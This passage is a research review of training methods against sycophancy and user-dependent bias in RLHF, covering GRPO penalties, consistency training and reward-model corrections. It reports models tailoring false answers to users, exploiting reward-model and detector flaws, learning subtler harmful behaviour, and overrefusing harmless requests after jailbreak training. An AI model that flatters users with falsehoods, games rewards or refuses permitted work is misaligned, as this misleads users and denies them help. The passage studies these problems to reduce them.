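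A different problem arises if users judge debates about their own questions, because debaters that can read a user's introduction can adapt to it. The dishonest debater might appeal to what people with Jimmy's background tend to believe, while the honest one might explain why that belief is mistaken. Experiments would be needed to find out which of them gains more. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a policy learned to target the users who reward bad answers, but those users had no opposing debater to warn them.

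None of these debate and critique studies measured whether the labels, or the behavior of models trained on them, varied with the user's apparent competence. The comparison of mainstream and skeptical judges comes closest, but it grouped judges by their beliefs about COVID-19 and did not vary who was asking.

A direct test would randomly assign raters to see the same pairs of true and false answers with either Jimmy's or Williams's introduction, and with or without a debate. If the true answer wins less often with Jimmy's introduction, the raters are adjusting to the user, and the test would show whether debate narrows the difference. Suppose the true answer wins about 60% of the time and the difference without debate is ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that debate removes the difference entirely, the test would need about 750 independent ratings in each of the four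 groups. Running it separately with expert and novice raters would show whether debate corrects the novices' mistakes or only makes the experts more accurate.

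## Training models to ignore irrelevant facts about the user

Expert labels and debate reduce raters' mistakes. Developers can also train a model directly to give people with different backgrounds answers with the same substance. This might protect Jimmy even if some mistakes remain in the data.

### What should stay the same

Jimmy and Williams should get the same facts and warnings, though Jimmy's answer can use plainer words or explain more. A rule requiring identical wording would penalize these harmless differences.

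Demir and colleagues express a looser goal. They write H(y) for what an answer y conveys, and ask that two versions of a prompt, x and x′, lead to the same content about equally often:

P(H(y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(y) = h | x′) for every h

Their H covers an answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. For the user's education, H would have to leave out vocabulary and the amount of explanation. Since no general formula extracts H from free text, they used a reward model's scores as a substitute.

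### Matched prompts and ordinary reinforcement learning

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of training prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male. A language model labeled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. It should not in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and it should in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. In the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the answer may either reflect the difference or ignore it.

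They started with a 4-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on conversations without reference to people. This model treated the groups almost alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on pairs where the difference should not matter, using the Skywork reward model that they had found to favor answers tailored to each group.

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful, as measured by the reward on new prompts that mention no people, but it also widened the gaps between groups. Of the five trained versions, this one had the largest gap on yes-or-no decisions about people and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three AI judges also rated its free-text answers lower than the starting model's on all four criteria: whether the advice would be the same for the other group, whether it assumed the same ability, whether its tone was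 neutral, and whether it avoided needless remarks about race or gender. The judges agreed only modestly beyond chance, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating.

GRPO's standardization removes differences in average score between prompts but not preferences among the answers to a prompt, so it cannot prevent this. Suppose a warm answer scores 2 and a direct list scores 1 when the prompt mentions a woman, and the reverse when it mentions a man. After standardization, both sets of scores average zero, and the scores alone don't show that the reward model treats the two prompts differently.

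### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four additions to GRPO, each of which compares the two versions of a prompt.

Response Matching penalizes differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts, even when they reflect a harmless change, such as a different pronoun.

Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average. If needed, a simple program first swaps words such as "she" and "he" in the answer. Averaging lowers the reward for an answer that suits only one prompt, but an answer with scores of 10 and 2 still gets a higher reward than one with 5 and 5.

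Reward Expectation Matching penalizes the squared difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers, each scored under its own prompt. But the averages can differ even when the answers are equally good, because one prompt may shift all scores up or down by the same amount.

The fourth method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, solves this by scoring both sets under the same prompt. The policy writes 16 answers to the female prompt x and 16 to the male prompt x′. The program rewrites the second set to refer to a woman, and the reward model scores both sets under x. It then does the reverse under x′. With τ for the word swap, the penalty is

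½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Suppose that under the female prompt, the answers written for it average 5.0 and the rewritten ones 4.4. Under the male prompt, its own answers average 5.5 and the others 4.9. Comparing 5.0 with 5.5 would suggest that men get better answers, but the difference could be a level shift. Comparisons within each prompt cancel any such shift, and both favor the tailored answers by 0.6.

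Training then adjusts the credit for each answer. With the researchers' penalty weight of 0.1, an answer loses 0.06 points of credit if it scores one point above its set's average under its own prompt, and gains 0.06 if it scores one point above average under the other prompt. This favors answers that would suit either person.

### Slower growth, but no prevention

All four methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Response Matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly on free text. In one example, the user asked about the role of a change management executive, who was male in one version of the question and female in the other. The two answers began almost identically, but the one about a woman then described a champion of gender inclusion. The next-word probabilities differed very little on average, yet the judges gave the pair 27 out of 100. Comparing words can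 therefore be too weak as well as too strict, because a few small differences can change what the rest of the answer says.

Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but led the model to add whole paragraphs about race or gender, perhaps because such commentary scored well under both prompts. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching received the judges' highest scores, and most of its remaining faults were unnecessary remarks and disclaimers.

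Demir and colleagues conclude that every method slowed the growth of bias but none prevented it. Even with the fourth method, the reward model ended up scoring the answers written for a prompt's own group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than the other set, whereas it had scored the starting model's two sets nearly the same. Doubling the penalty's weight narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions but also lowered the reward, the judges' scores and accuracy on questions about equal treatment.

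In another experiment, they added prompts where race or gender should matter and applied the penalties only to pairs where it should not. According to the judges, this preserved the quality of answers that needed the information, while ordinary GRPO lowered it. But the fourth method got fewer questions right when the correct answer was to treat groups differently, and its gap in yes-or-no decisions ended up as large as ordinary GRPO's.

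These tests did not measure whether the free-text answers were true, and equal treatment does not guarantee truth. In the invented statue example, the true answer leads by 1.27 points when Williams asks and trails by 0.32 when Jimmy does. Reward Symmetrization would give both users the average, a lead of about 0.48, so training would favor the true answer for both. But if the true answer trailed by 1.5 points for Jimmy, the average would be about −0.12, and training would favor the false answer, "white", for both. The fourth method's penalty would be zero whether both users always heard the truth or neither ever did.

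### Learning from the answer to a clean prompt

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use a model's own answers as training targets. They take its answer to a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and train the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option.

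A second version works on the model's activations instead of its answers, minimizing the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts over the text they share at the end. Both versions were trained on some sets of questions and tested on another. The table shows how often the models avoided the wrong option the user suggested.

| Model | Before | After training on answers | After training on activations |
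|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The benefit was smallest for Gemini, which was initially the least sycophantic, and its gain from activation training could be due to chance. The source of the target answers also matters. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

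To train a model to ignore a user's education, the clean prompt could be the question alone, and the other prompt could add Jimmy's introduction. But Irpan and colleagues point out that their approach assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If the model tells anonymous users that the statues were white, training will teach it to tell Jimmy the same. And when the cue is the user's spelling or grammar, there may be no clean prompt unless someone rewrites the question.

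The method could also remove useful adaptation. Training on the clean answer would teach the model to give Jimmy the same wording as everyone else, and matching activations could suppress the information it needs to choose simpler words. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. In a related experiment, they trained Gemini to resist attempts to get around its safety rules. On one test, these attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time, down from 67.8%. But on another test, the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered, when those requests looked dangerous, fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. A similar side effect would be bad for users like Alexei, who already received unnecessary refusals.

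### Penalties on the reward model

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the reward model before using it to train a policy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry loss when the distribution of scores varies with a factor that should not matter. One version compares scores across all answers, and another compares them separately within the chosen and rejected answers.

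They tested the penalty on data in which the better answer began with "Yes, you are right" 80% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used this phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this share to 62.64% and the second to 19.78%. However, the users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can make the policy use a learned phrase less often, but not that it reduces agreement with false beliefs.

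Such a penalty could also miss the change of ranking that would harm Jimmy. Suppose "painted" scores 1 and "white" 0 for Williams, and the reverse for Jimmy. Both users have one score of 1 and one of 0, so the distributions match and the penalty is zero. If raters chose "white" on Jimmy's prompts, comparing chosen and rejected answers separately would also miss the problem. Yet the penalty would react to a harmless shift that raised or lowered both of one user's scores equally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that matching distributions is necessary for the invariance they want but does not guarantee it. A more direct penalty would compare the difference in score between the same two answers for both users.

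*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes another reward-model method, which separates the features that should determine the score from those that should not. The paper reports that this makes scores less sensitive to answer length and sycophancy.

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) instead limit how much a reward model's average confidence in the raters' choices can differ between groups. They tested three versions of this constraint on questions that can elicit stereotyped answers. For Gemma-2-2B, the bias score on questions without enough information to answer fell from 14.73 to between 6.81 and 12.96, depending on the version, and accuracy on the answerable questions changed by no more than about one point.

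Their framework distinguishes sensitive attributes, such as gender, from attributes that a model may use in context, such as education. Using education makes sense when choosing vocabulary but not when choosing facts, so it would need different treatment for each. The constraint also takes raters' choices as the standard, so a reward model would satisfy it by learning "white" from Jimmy's raters as confidently as "painted" from Williams's.

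Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, which is closer to a check on truth. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt that contains a false belief would take too much computation, so they also propose a single penalty for all of them. The single penalty keeps agreement from increasing on average, though agreement could still rise on some prompts. They suggest detecting agreement with an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's activations, but warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

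Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized long answers while training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The answers became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. A developer who rewarded short, simple answers for novices might cause the same problem.

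Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. Developers have to examine the answers a policy writes after training against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had been reported with enough evidence of this kind.

### What users would lose

A model that ignored everything about its users would also lose the ability to explain things at the right level. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of explaining to a high school graduate why the sky is blue. An explanation based on the "solar zenith angle" introduces a term the reader may not know, while one about sunlight hitting little bits of air may tell them nothing new.

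The researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Readers who did not know the intended level identified it correctly for about 50% of these explanations, compared with 79% of a smaller set that the researchers had collected from websites. Many of GPT-4's explanations seemed suited to high school graduates, whatever the intended level.

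In a second study, adults with different levels of education judged whether an explanation introduced something new and connected it to what they already knew. The website explanations met both conditions about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. For people with a graduate education in physics, GPT-4's explanations intended for their level met both conditions for only 19% of questions.

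These results show that people need different explanations and that GPT-4 often failed to provide them. They do not show exactly how much users would lose without tailoring, because the learners did not rate a standard explanation for comparison. The study also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may do better. Still, a standard answer would probably not suit Jimmy. Joshi and colleagues describe GPT-4's default explanations as similar to its high school ones, but the default ones were harder to read, scoring 41.0 on a common readability scale, compared with 45.5 for the high school explanations and 53.8 for the elementary school ones.

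Tailoring also changed the kind of explanation. About 64% of GPT-4's explanations for graduates described how something happens, compared with 55% of those for people with an elementary education. The others described its purpose. The statement that plants shed pollen to reproduce is true but leaves out how they do it. Anyone testing whether two answers have the same substance must decide when such an omission matters.

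### Adapting the methods to education

To study education, researchers would need pairs of prompts that differ only in the signal of competence, like those in the proposed test of reward models. For example, one prompt could include "I left school at 16" and the other "I have a doctorate", with the rest of the text identical. If the two prompts differed in the fluency of their English, they would still have to contain the same information.

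A single label for each pair, as in Demir and colleagues' data, would not be enough, because for the statue question the facts should stay the same while the vocabulary may change. Their fourth method would also need a different way to rewrite answers, because swapping a few words cannot turn an explanation for a novice into one for an expert. Otherwise, a plain answer might score lower under Williams's prompt just because it is too basic for her, and the method would penalize useful tailoring.

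One solution is to separate the check on substance from the score for helpfulness:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · [F(q, y) + M(q, y)]

Here q is the question without irrelevant facts about the user, F is the number of false claims in the answer, and M is the number of essential points it leaves out. q must keep facts that change the right answer, such as a patient's age. The ordinary reward r still depends on the whole prompt, so it can favor plain words for Jimmy and technical ones for Williams.

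In the statue example, suppose λ is 1, "white" counts as one false claim, and neither answer leaves out an essential point. The true answer's lead rises from 1.27 to 2.27 points for Williams and from −0.32 to 0.68 for Jimmy. The difference between the users stays the same, but the true answer now scores higher for both. If both answers are true and complete, the check has no effect, and the reward model can still score the clearer one higher.

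This depends on a reliable list of facts and essential points, which experts could write. The policy might still learn to pass the check without becoming more honest, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned subtler harmful behavior when a filter removed the obvious cases. Researchers would therefore have to test the trained policy on new questions, with experts counting errors, omissions and needless refusals for each kind of user. They should also have people with different levels of education read the answers and take a quiz on them, to find out whether the model has kept its answers accurate but made them harder to understand.
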